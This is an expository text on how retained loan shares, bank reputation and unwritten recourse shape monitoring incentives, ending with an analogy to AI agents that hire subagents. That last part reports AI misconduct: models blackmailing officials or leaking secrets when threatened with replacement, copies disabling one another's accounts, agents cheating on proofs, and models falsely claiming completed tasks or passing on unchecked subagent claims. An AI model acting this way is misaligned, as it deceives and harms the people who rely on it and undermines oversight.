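Keeping 10 percent of the loan would give the bank enough reason to monitor, but the bank wouldn't choose to keep it. It would lose more by tying up cash in that share than it would gain from the better price, so without a track record it would sell the whole loan and not monitor.

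The last row requires buyers to be sure that the bank will really hold any share it says it is keeping. After a default, the bank then has to keep

α = m/(δΔβP),

where P is the price of a monitored loan, here $104.50. This comes to 8.4 percent, and the cash it ties up costs the bank $1.05. The prospect of paying that $1.05 next time is what keeps a bank with a good record monitoring. Neglect makes a default 10 percentage points more likely, so it costs 0.95 × 0.10 × $1.05 = $0.10, the same as monitoring.

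The 8.4 percent share works mainly as a fine. After a default, a bank's desire to regain its good record is enough to make it monitor the current loan. It keeps the share because buyers would treat a smaller one as cheating and would then trust its next loan only if it kept the full 10 percent. In the example, the bank could gain about $0.03 immediately by selling the whole loan and neglecting it, but would lose about $1 in later profits. Monitored loans default only one time in twenty, so the bank seldom has to keep a share.

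A bank with a good record does equally well over time whether or not it can commit to keeping a share. But a bank that can commit also monitors after a default, which makes borrowers better off, at least if they or their workers and suppliers benefit from monitoring. Committing to a share is also more stable than relying on a record. A bank that relies on its record alone must monitor exactly 6 percent of the time after a default, although it would do just as well by monitoring more or less often. Winton and Yerramilli consider this balance fragile, especially if the bank's costs change in ways that buyers don't notice quickly.

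The combination works best for loans on which there is little to lose. In the riskier example, a default would have to cost the bank $0.90/(0.95 × 0.05) = $18.95 to make it monitor, but having to keep 30 percent of its next loan would cost it only $1.61. For some risky loans, a bank with a good record can instead keep a share and monitor, while a bank with a bad record sells everything and doesn't monitor. But Winton and Yerramilli show that when the borrower's outside option is zero, this arrangement fails whenever the better one does. The bank in the riskier example therefore has to keep its 30 percent regardless of its record, unless buyers are much less forgiving.

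In the model, a rule requiring every bank to keep 5 percent of its loans can also be wasteful. With the safer loan, a bank under this rule would keep 5 percent after a repaid loan and 9.2 percent after a default. It would monitor as it did before, but tying up the extra cash would cost it about $0.60 a loan. The rule is more useful where buyers couldn't otherwise trust a bank to hold its share, if regulators check that it does. Even then, the best share depends on the bank's need for cash and the kind of loan, and both change over time.

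### Why booms undermine the record

Suppose that demand for the safer loan, which has been constant so far, occasionally doubles, and that buyers can see how much the bank lends but not how much borrowers wanted. A bank that meets the extra demand has twice as much to monitor, so neglecting to monitor saves it $0.20 instead of $0.10. But its record is worth no more than before, because the next period will probably be normal. In normal periods the saving from neglect exactly equals the damage to the record, so any increase in lending makes neglect worthwhile. Winton and Yerramilli conclude that when booms are uncommon and the bank can't commit to keeping a share, a bank that meets the extra demand doesn't monitor.

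The bank could turn the extra borrowers away and go on monitoring. A bank with a good record has more reason to do this, because buyers will pay it more for a normal volume of loans. In a moderate boom, banks with good records may hold back while banks with bad records expand, but in a large enough boom both expand. In the example, each extra loan brings the bank $3.92 even if it doesn't monitor. Buyers pay $1.00 more for a loan when they expect monitoring, and that extra dollar is worth only $1.12 to the bank, so even a bank with a good record expands when demand doubles.

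Booms can also reduce monitoring in normal times. When demand is so high that every bank expands and nobody expects monitoring, a good record doesn't raise the price of a loan, so more frequent booms make the record less valuable. In the example, the value of a good reputation exceeds the cost of monitoring by only about 6 percent. If demand doubled in one period out of ten, that margin would disappear and the bank would never monitor.

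A bank can solve the problem by credibly keeping a share of its loans. When demand doubles, a bank with a good record can keep 5 percent of the two loans. Its share gives it $0.10 of incentive and its record another $0.10, which together cover the $0.20 cost of monitoring. After a default, it would keep 9.2 percent. A buyer who sees a bank expanding quickly should therefore want it to keep more of each loan, even if its record is excellent.

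This result depends partly on the model treating the larger volume in a boom as one bigger loan, which succeeds or fails as a whole. A real bank that expands makes more separate loans, and buyers who could follow all of them would have better evidence of neglect. But defaults often come years after a loan is made, so the bank may sell many more loans before buyers see how the first ones turned out.

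### Punishing a bank and learning about it

In Winton and Yerramilli's model, buyers learn nothing from a default about what kind of bank they are dealing with. The bank can still monitor its next loan as well as before. Reputation works as a sanction in which buyers pay less after a default because they correctly expect the bank to monitor less.

Reputation can also mean a belief about what someone is like. Diamond (1991), in *Monitoring and Reputation*, applied this idea to borrowers, some of whom can choose only safe projects, some only risky ones, and some either. Lenders gradually learn from repayments which kind each borrower probably is. A borrower with a good enough record has so much to lose that it chooses safe projects without supervision, and it can then borrow directly from investors instead of from a bank.

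*Reputation and signaling in asset sales* (Hartman-Glaser, 2017) models a seller who knows whether its asset is good, facing buyers who don't. Some sellers are always honest, and others are honest only when honesty is profitable. Without reputations, a seller with a good asset could prove its quality by keeping a large enough share. A seller with a reputation for honesty can keep less because buyers partly believe what it says. But a dishonest seller can then keep a small share of a bad asset and call it good, so a retained share no longer proves quality. The price depends more on the retained share when the seller's reputation is worse.

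A simplified example without retained shares shows why a trusted seller can gain more by lying. Suppose half of all loans are good and worth $107, the rest are worth $104, and dishonest sellers always say their loans are good. If buyers think a seller is 80 percent likely to be honest, they pay $106.50 for a loan it calls good. If they think it is only 20 percent likely to be honest, they pay $105.67. Lying about a bad loan therefore earns the trusted seller an extra $2.50 and the distrusted one an extra $1.67. In Hartman-Glaser's full model, where sellers also consider their future sales, dishonest sellers lie more often as their reputation improves.

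In Winton and Yerramilli's model, a bank with a better reputation monitors at least as much as one with a worse reputation. After a default, a bank regains its reputation as soon as a borrower repays a loan. In Hartman-Glaser's model, however, buyers always discover a lie after the sale, and a seller caught lying can never again pass for an honest one. From then on, it has to keep a share of each good asset to prove its quality.

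The difference matters most to a buyer when a bank has a long clean record. That record is good evidence about the bank if reputation is a belief, although a dishonest bank might be about to exploit it. But if reputation is a sanction, a long record is no better evidence than a short one, and buyers should ask what the bank would lose by neglecting this loan.

### Lead banks after large bankruptcies

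Both kinds of reputation suggest that a bank should have to keep more of its loans after a bad run. Gopalan, Nanda and Yerramilli tested this on American syndicated loans made from 1991 to 2006 in *Does Poor Performance Damage the Reputation of Financial Intermediaries?* (2011). They identified lead banks that had a year in which the loans outstanding to bankrupt borrowers exceeded 10 percent of the amount the bank arranged in an average year. They then compared loans to the same borrower from banks that had and had not suffered such losses the year before.

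After large bankruptcies among their borrowers, lead banks kept 4.95 percentage points more of the loans they arranged (standard error 2.2). The average share in the sample was about 53 percent, which includes loans that the bank funded alone. Among smaller arrangers, part of the increase came from keeping more of each syndicated loan, about 4 points on top of an average of 26 percent, and the rest came from syndicating less often. Other lenders also joined fewer of the banks' syndicates, and those with the widest choice of lead banks cut back most. Of the 88 affected lead banks, 23 stopped syndicating loans within a year of the first episode. For the rest, the effects faded after about two years.

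A lead bank might also keep a larger share of its loans because it had lost capital, or because its borrowers had become riskier. Gopalan and colleagues still found the result after controlling for the bank's capital and for the industries and states of the bankrupt firms. They also found that the shares kept by banks of almost the same size, but without large bankruptcies among their borrowers, hardly changed, which makes a general downturn among similar banks an unlikely explanation.

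The biggest lead banks escaped this punishment. The top 5 percent of arrangers, which made almost half of the loans, did not keep larger shares of their loans after large bankruptcies. Neither did banks that arranged more than a quarter of the loans in the borrower's industry or state. One explanation is that other lenders had little doubt about large banks' ability. Another is that they needed to keep their access to those banks' loans. Some lenders accused J.P. Morgan Chase of hiding the condition of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, when it arranged a loan for the firm. According to press reports that Gopalan and colleagues cite, many of the banks in the loan were reluctant to join legal action because J.P. Morgan could shut them out of later deals.

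In the syndicated market, reputation did least to discipline the banks that arranged the most lending, because a lender that offended a dominant bank risked losing its supply of loans. This seriously limits reputation as a source of monitoring. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, by contrast, buyers can punish even a monopolist bank by paying less for its next loan.

The increase in the share also seemed smaller when many lead banks suffered large bankruptcies in the same year, and larger when the loans failed early or carried low interest rates. We would expect this pattern if lenders were trying to separate bad work from bad luck. But the differences were too imprecise to be sure of in the main comparison, and were clear only under a second method that didn't compare loans made to the same borrower. If lenders do excuse failures that many banks share, a bank has a reason to make the same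 risky loans as everyone else.

Gopalan and colleagues interpret reputation as lenders' opinion of a bank's ability, which is closer to learning about the bank than to punishing it. Winton and Yerramilli cite the same finding in support of their own model. The evidence doesn't settle whether buyers are learning or punishing, because in either case sensible buyers would react most strongly to the defaults most likely to result from neglect. Gopalan and colleagues' study shows that bad results hurt smaller lead banks, but it doesn't measure monitoring, so it doesn't show that those banks monitor more as a result.

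Reputation had not replaced the retained share in this market either. In the example with the safer loan, a bank with a good record keeps nothing, but lead banks in the sample typically kept a substantial part of a loan even without recent bankruptcies. These shares come from the commercial database that Blickle and colleagues later found to be a poor guide to what lead banks still hold after a few days, at least for loans meant for institutional investors. Some of the extra share that lenders demanded after large bankruptcies may therefore also have been temporary.

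### The years before 2008

Winton and Yerramilli cite some evidence from the boom before the financial crisis that fits their model. Bord and Santos studied syndicated loans made between 2004 and 2008, some of which went to collateralized loan obligations, funds that buy corporate loans and sell claims on them. Loans that banks sold to these funds at the outset later did worse than other loans from the same bank, and the lead banks had kept less of them. An earlier study, with less complete data on what the funds bought, had found only limited signs of this, mostly in loans from 2005 to 2007. Blickle and colleagues found instead that sold loans did slightly better, but they covered a much longer period.

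The loans sold to the funds also carried higher interest rates, so buyers may have realised that these loans were riskier. In the model, buyers know that banks neglect their loans in a boom, and they pay accordingly. But Winton and Yerramilli concede that many real buyers before 2008 seem to have been more credulous.

A bank protects its record because buyers will pay less after a default. If credulous buyers in the example paid $104.50 for every loan, whatever had happened to the last one, G would be zero, and even a bank that expected to sell loans for decades would save the $0.10. A long boom can have a similar effect even with more careful buyers, because borrowers who can easily refinance seldom default, so careful and careless banks have similar records.

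## Implicit recourse: supporting sold loans without a duty to

A bank can protect its record without monitoring. It can wait until a sold loan fails and then provide implicit recourse, which means paying the buyers for part of their losses though no contract requires it.

Buyers with an explicit guarantee can sue a bank that doesn't pay, while those who rely on implicit recourse can only stop dealing with it. Implicit recourse also differs from a reputation for monitoring. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, the buyers of a failed loan bear the loss, and the bank suffers only when it sells its next loan. A bank that gives recourse bears the loss instead, so it may keep a good record even if it never monitored.

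### Why the promise has to stay unwritten

Under the *Interagency Guidance on Implicit Recourse in Asset Securitizations* (2002), issued by the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve and OTS, US banks that sold loans still had to hold capital against written promises to cover losses. A bank normally had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of credit card loans it kept. If it sold the loans but promised in writing to cover the first $5 of losses, it had to hold $5. If it made no promise, or only an unwritten one, it held nothing unless it later supported the buyers. It then generally had to hold capital against the whole pool as though it had never sold the loans, which brought the figure back to $8.

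Bankruptcy law gave banks another reason not to promise support. Banks usually sell card loans to a special purpose vehicle, a legal shell with no employees that borrows from investors to buy the loans and follows rules fixed in advance. If the bank fails, its creditors can't touch the vehicle's loans, as long as the bank really sold them. A judge who finds that the bank agreed to bear the losses may decide that it only borrowed against the loans, and let the creditors have them. Investors must therefore expect recourse that the bank doesn't owe them, and Gorton and Souleles (2007), in *Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization*, conclude that it has to be "subtle and rare".

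Recourse can be hard to distinguish from ordinary management of a pool. Under the 2002 guidance, a bank gives recourse if it buys overdue card balances back from a pool at face value when they are worth less, but not if it improves the pool by adding good, newly eligible accounts at the contract price. Supervisors look at whether the bank has exposed its own earnings or capital to loss. The guidance doesn't forbid recourse, but supervisors who find it may make the bank hold capital against all its existing pools and may refuse to treat its future deals as sales.

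### The effective stake

Suppose a bank keeps the share α of a loan, and buyers expect it to make good a fraction g of their losses on the rest. It can do this only if it is solvent when the loan fails, which has probability s. A default then costs the bank α(R − C) on its own share and, on average, (1 − α)gs(R − C) in support. The bank monitors if

[α + (1 − α)gs]Δ(R − C) ≥ m.

The expression in square brackets is the bank's effective stake. With α = 0.10, g = 0.5 and s = 0.9, the stake is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 50.5 percent. In the earlier example, monitoring a $100 loan cost $0.90 and added $3.00 to the expected repayment, so the bank needed a stake of at least 30 percent to cover the cost. A bank that kept 10 percent and gave no support would gain only $0.30 from monitoring, before its cost. With the support it gains about $1.52.

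Support is also cheaper for the bank than keeping a share, because it ties up no cash at the start. Suppose the bank is certain to survive, sells the whole loan and will cover 30 percent of any loss. Buyers pay $107 for the monitored loan and $0.90 for the expected support. With β at 0.05, and after spending an expected $0.90 on support and $0.90 on monitoring, the bank ends up with $107.90 × 1.05 − $0.90 − $0.90 = $111.50, compared with $109.85 from keeping 30 percent of the loan.

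The weak point is s. The table shows what happens to a bank that keeps 10 percent of the loan and is expected to cover half of the buyers' losses.

| Chance that the bank is solvent when the loan fails | Effective stake | Gain from monitoring | Does it monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | $1.65 | Yes |
| 90% | 50.5% | $1.52 | Yes |
| 60% | 37% | $1.11 | Yes |
| 40% | 28% | $0.84 | No |
| 0% | 10% | $0.30 | No |

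Below a chance of about 44 percent, the bank stops monitoring. Its buyers then hold riskier loans just when they can least count on support. The chance that matters is also lower than the bank's general chance of survival if the recession that ruins its borrowers also damages the bank. (The formula is a little generous to the retained share. The owners of a failing bank lose interest in that too, since the creditors will get it.)

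### Why a bank would pay

Gorton and Souleles ask why a bank would keep a promise that nobody can enforce. In their model, the bank funds two projects, one itself and one through a vehicle. Its effort, which investors can't see, raises the chance that each project succeeds. The bank learns how both projects turned out before it decides which one the vehicle gets.

Suppose each project returns $180 with a 60 percent chance and $40 otherwise, and the vehicle needs to borrow $90 at 5 percent interest. Investors must expect to get back at least $94.50 on average. When one project succeeds and the other fails, the bank keeps the good one. The vehicle gets a good project only if both succeed, which happens 36 percent of the time, so its average return is $90.40, compared with $124 for a project picked at random. Investors would not lend even if the vehicle promised them everything it had.

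Investors would lend if the bank could commit to covering the vehicle's debt whenever at least one of the two projects succeeded. They would then lose money only when both failed, which happens 16 percent of the time, and would accept a promised repayment of $104.88. It would no longer matter which project the bank gave them. But when only one project fails, honouring the promise costs the bank $104.88 − $40 = $64.88. In a single round the bank would refuse to pay, and investors don't lend to the vehicle because they foresee this.

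Over many rounds, investors can punish a bank that refuses to support its sold loans by never lending to its vehicles again. In the example, this deters the bank if access to such lending is worth at least $3.24 a year to it, because $3.24 a year forever is worth $64.88 at 5 percent. In the model, the bank benefits from this access because a vehicle can't go bankrupt, so the bank avoids bankruptcy costs on the loans it moves there, although it may lose some tax deductions. For the benefit to reach $3.24 a year, bankruptcy would have to destroy about half the value of the failed projects, even if the bank lost no tax deductions.

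Smaller rescues are much easier to sustain. The bank in Gorton and Pennacchi's study saved between 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points a year by selling loans. If access to the market saves a bank $0.50 a year on a $100 pool, the bank could justify spending up to $10 on support to avoid losing that access forever, but less than $0.50 to avoid losing it for one year.

Gorton and Souleles show that support can be an equilibrium, but there are others. If investors never expect support, they never lend, and the bank has no market access to protect. The threat of losing market access also requires investors to turn down a bank's new securities even when the price looks good.

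### What card investors paid for

If investors count on support, they should care whether the sponsor, the bank that set up the pool, will survive to provide it. Gorton and Souleles tested this on credit card securities issued between 1988 and 1999. All the senior securities in their sample were rated AAA, the top rating, so investors who relied only on the card loans for repayment would have had little reason to distinguish between sponsors.

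Investors did charge weaker sponsors more. Sponsors with the weakest ratings paid about 46 basis points more than sponsors rated AA, when the average spread over LIBOR was just under 50 basis points. The difference was about 51 basis points after allowing for the age of the accounts, their bad debts and the protection built into the pool. The comparison relies on changes in a sponsor's rating over time, so lasting differences between pools can't explain the gap. When Gorton and Souleles added junior securities to the sample, a weak sponsor raised the yield by 42 basis points, more than the extra 29 that investors demanded for holding a junior security.

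This is better evidence than Gorton and Pennacchi could get from one bank that was almost certain to survive. But a sponsor's failure can hurt investors even if they never expected support. The sponsor usually runs the card accounts, its insolvency can force the pool to repay investors early, and a judge might undo the sale. Each would lead investors to charge a weak sponsor more, and the test doesn't separate these effects from the effect of losing support.

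The model also implies that riskier banks should securitise more, because they have more to gain from avoiding bankruptcy costs. Gorton and Souleles found some support for this among nearly 400 banks from 1991 to 2000. Among banks that securitised card loans, those with the weakest ratings securitised about 3.4 percentage points more of their assets than those rated AA, though the difference fell just short of significance at the 5 percent level. Without controls for lasting differences between banks, mid-rated banks securitised less than the safest ones. If the finding is right, the banks whose investors rely most on unwritten support are also the ones least likely to be able to provide it.

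### Seventeen rescues

Card pools contain a clause that gives the bank an immediate reason to support them. Suppose cardholders pay 18 percent a year, investors receive 7 percent, running the accounts costs 2 percent and bad debts take 5 percent. That leaves an excess spread of 4 percent. If bad debts rise to 9 percent, the spread falls to zero, and after three months at zero or below the pool must start repaying investors ahead of schedule, which is called early amortization. The pool stops buying new card balances, so the bank has to fund its customers' spending itself. This would have been close to impossible for some banks, such as AT&T's card bank, which managed card loans worth 265 times the assets on its own balance sheet.

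Higgins and Mason (2003), in *What Is the Value of Recourse to Asset Backed Securities?*, searched news reports from 1987 to 2001 and found 17 rescues by 10 card banks. The rescues supported securities worth about $35.5 billion, or 7.5 percent of all public card securities issued in the United States up to May 2002. The banks used several methods, and Household Finance combined two in its 1995 rescue.

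| What the bank did | Number of rescues |
|---|---|
| Added new or better accounts to the pool | 6 |
| Sold new card balances to the pool at a discount | 4 |
| Increased the pool's protection against losses | 4 |
| Loosened the conditions for early amortization | 2 |
| Removed weak accounts | 1 |
| Waived its fee for running the accounts | 1 |

These methods differ in who pays. A bank that sells $100 of new balances to the pool for $97 gives investors $3. A bank that moves better accounts into the pool leaves itself with worse ones, though under the 2002 guidance this might not count as recourse if the accounts were eligible and sold at the agreed price. Loosening the conditions for early amortization gives investors no money and removes some of their protection.

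Shareholders generally welcomed the rescues. In the 14 cases with usable share prices, the sponsor's shares rose by an average of 1.0 percent over two days after adjusting for market movements, with gains in 10 cases. Shares in other card issuers rose by 0.66 percent. Higgins and Mason suggest that investors took a rescue as a sign that the trouble in the pool was temporary. The rise in rivals' shares is consistent with investors also learning something about how the whole industry would behave.

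Investors bought the banks' later securities on much the same terms as before, but the banks took longer to issue them. The gap between the last issue before a rescue and the next one used for comparison averaged over four times the bank's normal interval. The average was 2.3 times the normal interval for similar card banks at about the same dates, or 1.46 times without one extreme case. Higgins and Mason conclude that the penalty for recourse is reduced access to the market.

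That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the repeated game, in which investors shut out only banks that refuse support. The difference may come from how Higgins and Mason measured the delay, which includes the time before the rescue. Citibank's 1991 rescue came 266 days into a 290-day delay, and First Chicago's came 392 days into a 456-day delay. Citibank, AT&T and Sears each sold new securities the day after a rescue. The failing pools may have kept these banks out of the market until the rescues let them back in. Household Finance, however, waited more than two and a half years after its 1993 rescue to sell new securities.

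### The banks that did not pay

In the same period, two card pools entered early amortization without support, and their sponsors, Republic Bank in Delaware and Southeast Bank, both failed. The banks' failure probably explains the lack of support, rather than the other way around, because a failing bank has no money for a rescue and little future business to protect. Investors in both pools still got all their principal back through early amortization.

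The 17 rescues are also a selected sample. Higgins and Mason found them through reports that a rating agency had confirmed a pool's rating after a period of weak results. This method finds rescues that worked but misses failed attempts and support that was too small or too quiet to make the news. There were probably more cases than the press reported. Higgins and Mason wrote that rescues of the kind they studied had stopped after 1998, but the Federal Reserve told banks in *Implicit Recourse Provided to Asset Securitizations* (2002) that regulators had found a number of instances in the previous several months of banks giving support beyond what their contracts required.

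The sample also contains only banks that could afford to help. They were more profitable than other card banks, had steadier profits and held more liquid assets. Higgins and Mason limit their results to banks that needed to give support and did. A rise in the share price may therefore reflect the news that the bank was healthy enough to pay, and doesn't show that a weaker bank would gain from giving support.

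Most importantly, no healthy bank in the sample refused to help. The repeated-game explanation depends on how investors would treat a bank that refused, and nobody has seen that happen. We would expect no refusals if the threat of punishment worked perfectly, but also if banks stepped in only to avoid early amortization and never thought about punishment.

In 1996 regulators warned that support could bring a pool back onto the bank's balance sheet, but none of the 17 rescues had that result. *Credit Card Securitization and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Calomiris and Mason, 2003) describes a case in which regulators did act. NextBank had been absorbing its pools' bad debts by recording them as fraud losses, which the rules allowed it to cover. In 2001 regulators ordered it to reclassify the losses and put the sold loans back on its books. Its risk-weighted assets rose by 35 percent and its capital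 ratio fell from 17.35 to 5.38 percent in one quarter. The returning loans alone would have lowered the ratio only to about 13 percent, so the bank must also have lost much of its capital. The FDIC seized it soon afterwards, and its pools went into early amortization.

If a bank spends its last capital on loan buyers it owes nothing, the deposit insurer may bear the cost. Calomiris and Mason think regulators exaggerated this danger, because card banks that securitised held more capital relative to the assets on their balance sheets (10.2 percent on average) than those that did not (9.2 percent). A bank trying to exploit deposit insurance would have held as little as the rules allowed. But when they included the sold card loans, the securitising banks' average fell to about 8 percent, below the other card banks' average. The lower figure is the relevant one if the banks were going to support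 the sold loans.

### When support tells buyers something

A bank that expected its card business to collapse would have little reason to rescue a pool. Calomiris and Mason argue that investors can therefore learn more from voluntary support than from support required by a contract. Kuncl (2015), in *Securitization under Asymmetric Information over the Business Cycle*, models a related signal that the bank gives when it sells the loans. Some firms in his model can make good loans, some can make only bad ones, and buyers can't tell which is which. A seller promises buyers a minimum return in the next period and has to make up any shortfall. If it breaks the promise, buyers never buy new loans from it again.

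Keeping the promise costs the seller more if the loans are bad. Suppose a good loan returns $100 and the seller promises $102, so a seller of good loans pays $2. In a recession, a bad loan might return only $71, and a seller who passed it off as good would have to pay $31. That seller would do better to stop making loans and buy good ones from others, so buyers can take the promise as proof of quality. In a boom, a bad loan might return $94. A seller who passed it off as good would then pay only $8, and making bad loans may be worthwhile.

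(The returns of 71 and 94 come from the ratios Kuncl chose to match the performance of American subprime mortgage securities.) The exact condition for the promise to separate good sellers from bad ones, when the economy is in a steady state, is

A₁/A₀ > (1 − θB)q / (1 − θBq),

where A₁/A₀ is the productivity of good projects relative to bad ones, θ is the largest fraction of a loan that the seller may sell, q is the price of a good loan per dollar it costs to make, and B is the factor by which the promise raises that price. Kuncl sets θ at 0.75. If q were 1.05 and B were 1.02, the right-hand side would be about 1.25. In a recession, the ratio on the left is 1/0.71 = 1.41, so the promise separates the sellers. In a boom it is 1/0.94 = 1.06, and the promise fails.

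Sellers of good loans could try to set themselves apart again by promising more support, but a seller will break a promise that costs more than its future access to the market is worth. In a boom, the promise needed to deter imitators is larger than any that buyers would believe. Sellers of good and bad loans then make the same promise, so buyers can't use it to tell them apart. Bad loans accumulate during the boom and do little harm at first, but the longer the boom lasts, the more they deepen the next recession.

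Competition also limits how much support sellers promise. Each seller wants to promise slightly more than its rivals, which raises the cost of support and reduces the profit from selling loans. If that profit disappeared, a seller would lose nothing by being excluded from the market, and buyers would have no reason to believe any promise. Sellers therefore stop raising their promises while loan sales are still profitable. Buyers have to maintain a reputation for punishing sellers who break their promises, since each buyer might otherwise be tempted to forgive them.

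Kuncl's result depends on the assumption that good and bad projects become more alike in a boom. He bases the assumption on evidence that productivity differs less between American firms in good times. Winton and Yerramilli's model doesn't need it, but in both models a seller's reputation is least useful to buyers when lending grows fastest.

### Does support make the bank monitor?

In the effective-stake formula, a dollar of expected support counts the same as a dollar of retained loss. A bank that expects to pay for defaults has a reason to prevent them, so recourse should both insure the buyers and keep the bank monitoring. The same thing happens in Gorton and Souleles's model. In the example, if the vehicle's project fails and the bank's own succeeds, a bank that gives support is $140 worse off than if both had succeeded. If it had assigned the projects before learning how they turned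 out and gave no support, it would lose only its profit on the vehicle, about $49. A bank that supports the vehicle therefore has a stronger reason to make an effort on both projects.

This works only if the bank expects to pay for losses that its own neglect causes. Suppose it covers losses when a recession hurts every card issuer, because investors will forgive it and come back, but abandons a pool that has gone bad through poor management. Buyers are then insured against recessions, and the bank has no extra reason to monitor. Chiesa's guarantee instead left losses from the economy with buyers and losses from neglect with the bank. An unwritten promise can't specify which losses the bank will cover, so the bank's choice depends on what it thinks investors will punish.

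The bank's incentive to monitor also depends on the size of the loss. A bank that will spend up to $10 supporting a $100 pool of loans it has sold has much the same incentive as one that kept a $10 first-loss piece, so it has no reason to keep monitoring once losses are certain to exceed $10.

In Kuncl's model, the quality of a loan is fixed when the seller makes it, so the promise of recourse only reveals that quality and doesn't lead to monitoring. Kuncl then adds a form of moral hazard in which sellers can divert the money they raise instead of lending it. The threat of losing their reputation doesn't stop them, because they could sell many fictitious loans before anyone noticed. He finds that preventing this requires sellers to keep a large enough share of each loan.

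The evidence from card pools is mostly about insurance. Gorton and Souleles measured what investors charged, and Higgins and Mason measured share prices and the timing of new issues. Neither study measured how carefully a bank checked its cardholders or pursued late payments. Investors don't seem to have relied on the sponsor alone, since they also demanded about 10 basis points more for each extra percentage point of bad debts in the pool. To test recourse the way Hibbeln and Osterkamp tested retained shares, researchers would need to compare loans a bank was expected to support with loans it was not, but banks have good reason to keep that expectation out of their records.

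## How an AI agent that hires other agents resembles a lender that sells loans

An AI agent that takes a fixed-price job and hires other agents to do the work is in much the same position as a bank that has sold a loan.

### A software job

Suppose a wholesaler pays an agent $800 in advance for an online ordering system. This delegating agent hires two subcontractors at $150 each, one to write the ordering pages and the other to write the code that takes card payments. The system is worth $1,100 to the wholesaler if it works and $500 if it has a hidden fault, such as charging some orders twice. Without checking, it has a 90 percent chance of working. The delegating agent can read the code, place trial orders and send faulty work back. Checking in this way costs $9 in computing and raises the chance to 95 percent.

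Checking adds 0.05 × $600 = $30 to the expected value of the system, but the wholesaler has already paid, so the operator (the company that runs the delegating agent and receives its income) makes $500 if the agent skips the check and $491 if it checks. These figures are ten times those of the earlier $100 loan, apart from the price and the subcontractors' pay, and the incentive constraint is the same. The operator benefits from checking only if it bears at least 9/30 = 30 percent of the wholesaler's loss.

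| Loan sale | Software job |
|---|---|
| Loan buyer | Customer (the wholesaler) |
| Originator | Delegating agent and its operator |
| Borrower | Subcontractors |
| Screening | Choosing which agents to hire |
| Monitoring | Checking their work and sending it back |
| Cost of monitoring, m | Computing cost of the check, $9 |
| Repayment R, or C in default | Value of the system, $1,100 if it works and $500 if faulty |
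| Chance of success p, raised by Δ | 90 percent, raised by 5 points |

The wholesaler could check the code itself, but like Diamond's savers, it is paying someone else so that it doesn't have to. If it expected no checking, it would value the system at $1,040 rather than $1,070. If it then insisted on paying $30 less, the operator would lose $21 overall by skipping the check, so it would benefit from a way to prove that its agent checks.

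### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank sells a loan that already exists, while an agent promises a result. Unlike the buyer of a defaulted loan, a wholesaler whose ordering system won't start can complain that it never got what it paid for. The job is therefore more like a loan sold with recourse when faults show up immediately, but the incentive problem remains for faults that appear months later. Another difference is that a bank has to monitor for as long as the loan lasts, whereas the agent can finish checking before it delivers and can have bad code rewritten.

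Another difference is that the agent's income belongs to its operator. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running directly or through an operator, from its principal, on whose behalf it acts. In a chain of delegation, whoever assigns a subtask may be neither of them. Here the wholesaler is the principal, and a software company owns and operates the delegating agent, which assigns the subtasks. A penalty for bad work costs the company money, but it leads to more checking only if the company responds, for instance by changing the agent's instructions, computing budget or model. Banks have a milder version of this problem. A loan officer doesn't own the bank, but the bank can pay the officer a bonus.

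An agent's conduct also depends on its training, so it may check work without any incentive to do so or skip a check that would be worthwhile. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both habits. Pilot users found that the model kept re-verifying answers it had already verified, but internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that it could pass on claims from subagents, the agents working under it, without verifying them. A later *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, found the new model less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. An operator could get that improvement by switching models, without changing anyone's pay. The incentive constraint therefore predicts what an operator will want better than it predicts what its agent will do.

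### Do the agents have conflicting interests?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party gives work to another that knows more about the work and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that both conditions can hold when one AI agent supervises others. Each subcontractor has its own instructions, tools and intermediate results, which the supervisor doesn't automatically see. Reading everything would be hard, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long texts. The paper cites tests in which models threatened with replacement blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors as evidence that goals can diverge.

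Rauba and colleagues answer several objections in their paper. One is that language models may not be the rational maximisers of economic theory. They reply that developers train models to optimise an objective, so the assumption may fit models better than people. But a model trained to earn high scores will not necessarily respond to money its operator receives, which is the kind of incentive that matters in a loan sale. Rauba and colleagues also consider the objection that better technology will let supervisors see everything. They reply that a model's internal workings would still be hard to interpret, and that without monitoring costs there would be little reason to delegate. The last point seems too strong, because a supervisor may also delegate to get two tasks done at once.

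The opposing view is that agents with the same operator and aim have no conflict of interest, so if a subcontractor writes bad code, this is an error to find and fix, and no contract would have prevented it. Rauba and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that hidden information does no harm when agents have fully aligned incentives and report truthfully.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers some support for this view. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling one another's accounts and shutting down one another's programs. Because the copies had the same training, the conflict came from their contradictory instructions, which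 an operator can avoid giving. Anthropic also found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and responses.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask who operates the agents and who bears the loss.

| Who operates the agents | Conflict over the subcontractors' effort | Conflict over checking |
|---|---|---|
| The customer operates all of them | None over money | None over money |
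| One outside company operates all of them | None over money | Between the company and the customer |
| Separate companies operate them | Between the subcontractors' operators and the delegating agent's | Between the delegating agent's operator and the customer |

If the wholesaler operated all three agents, it would want the check, because it would pay $9 to avoid a $30 loss. If one outside company operates them, its agents may agree perfectly, but the company still saves $9 by skipping the check, which leaves the wholesaler with the $30 loss. The principal-agent analysis then applies to the company and the wholesaler, even if it explains little about the agents.

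Having one operator and one task doesn't guarantee honest work either. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a study in which agents had to prove mathematical theorems. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents searching it for techniques found fraudulent ones. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The operator needed a better way to check proofs, since the agents had no rival employers whose conflict it could have settled to prevent the cheating.

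### Cheating that spreads

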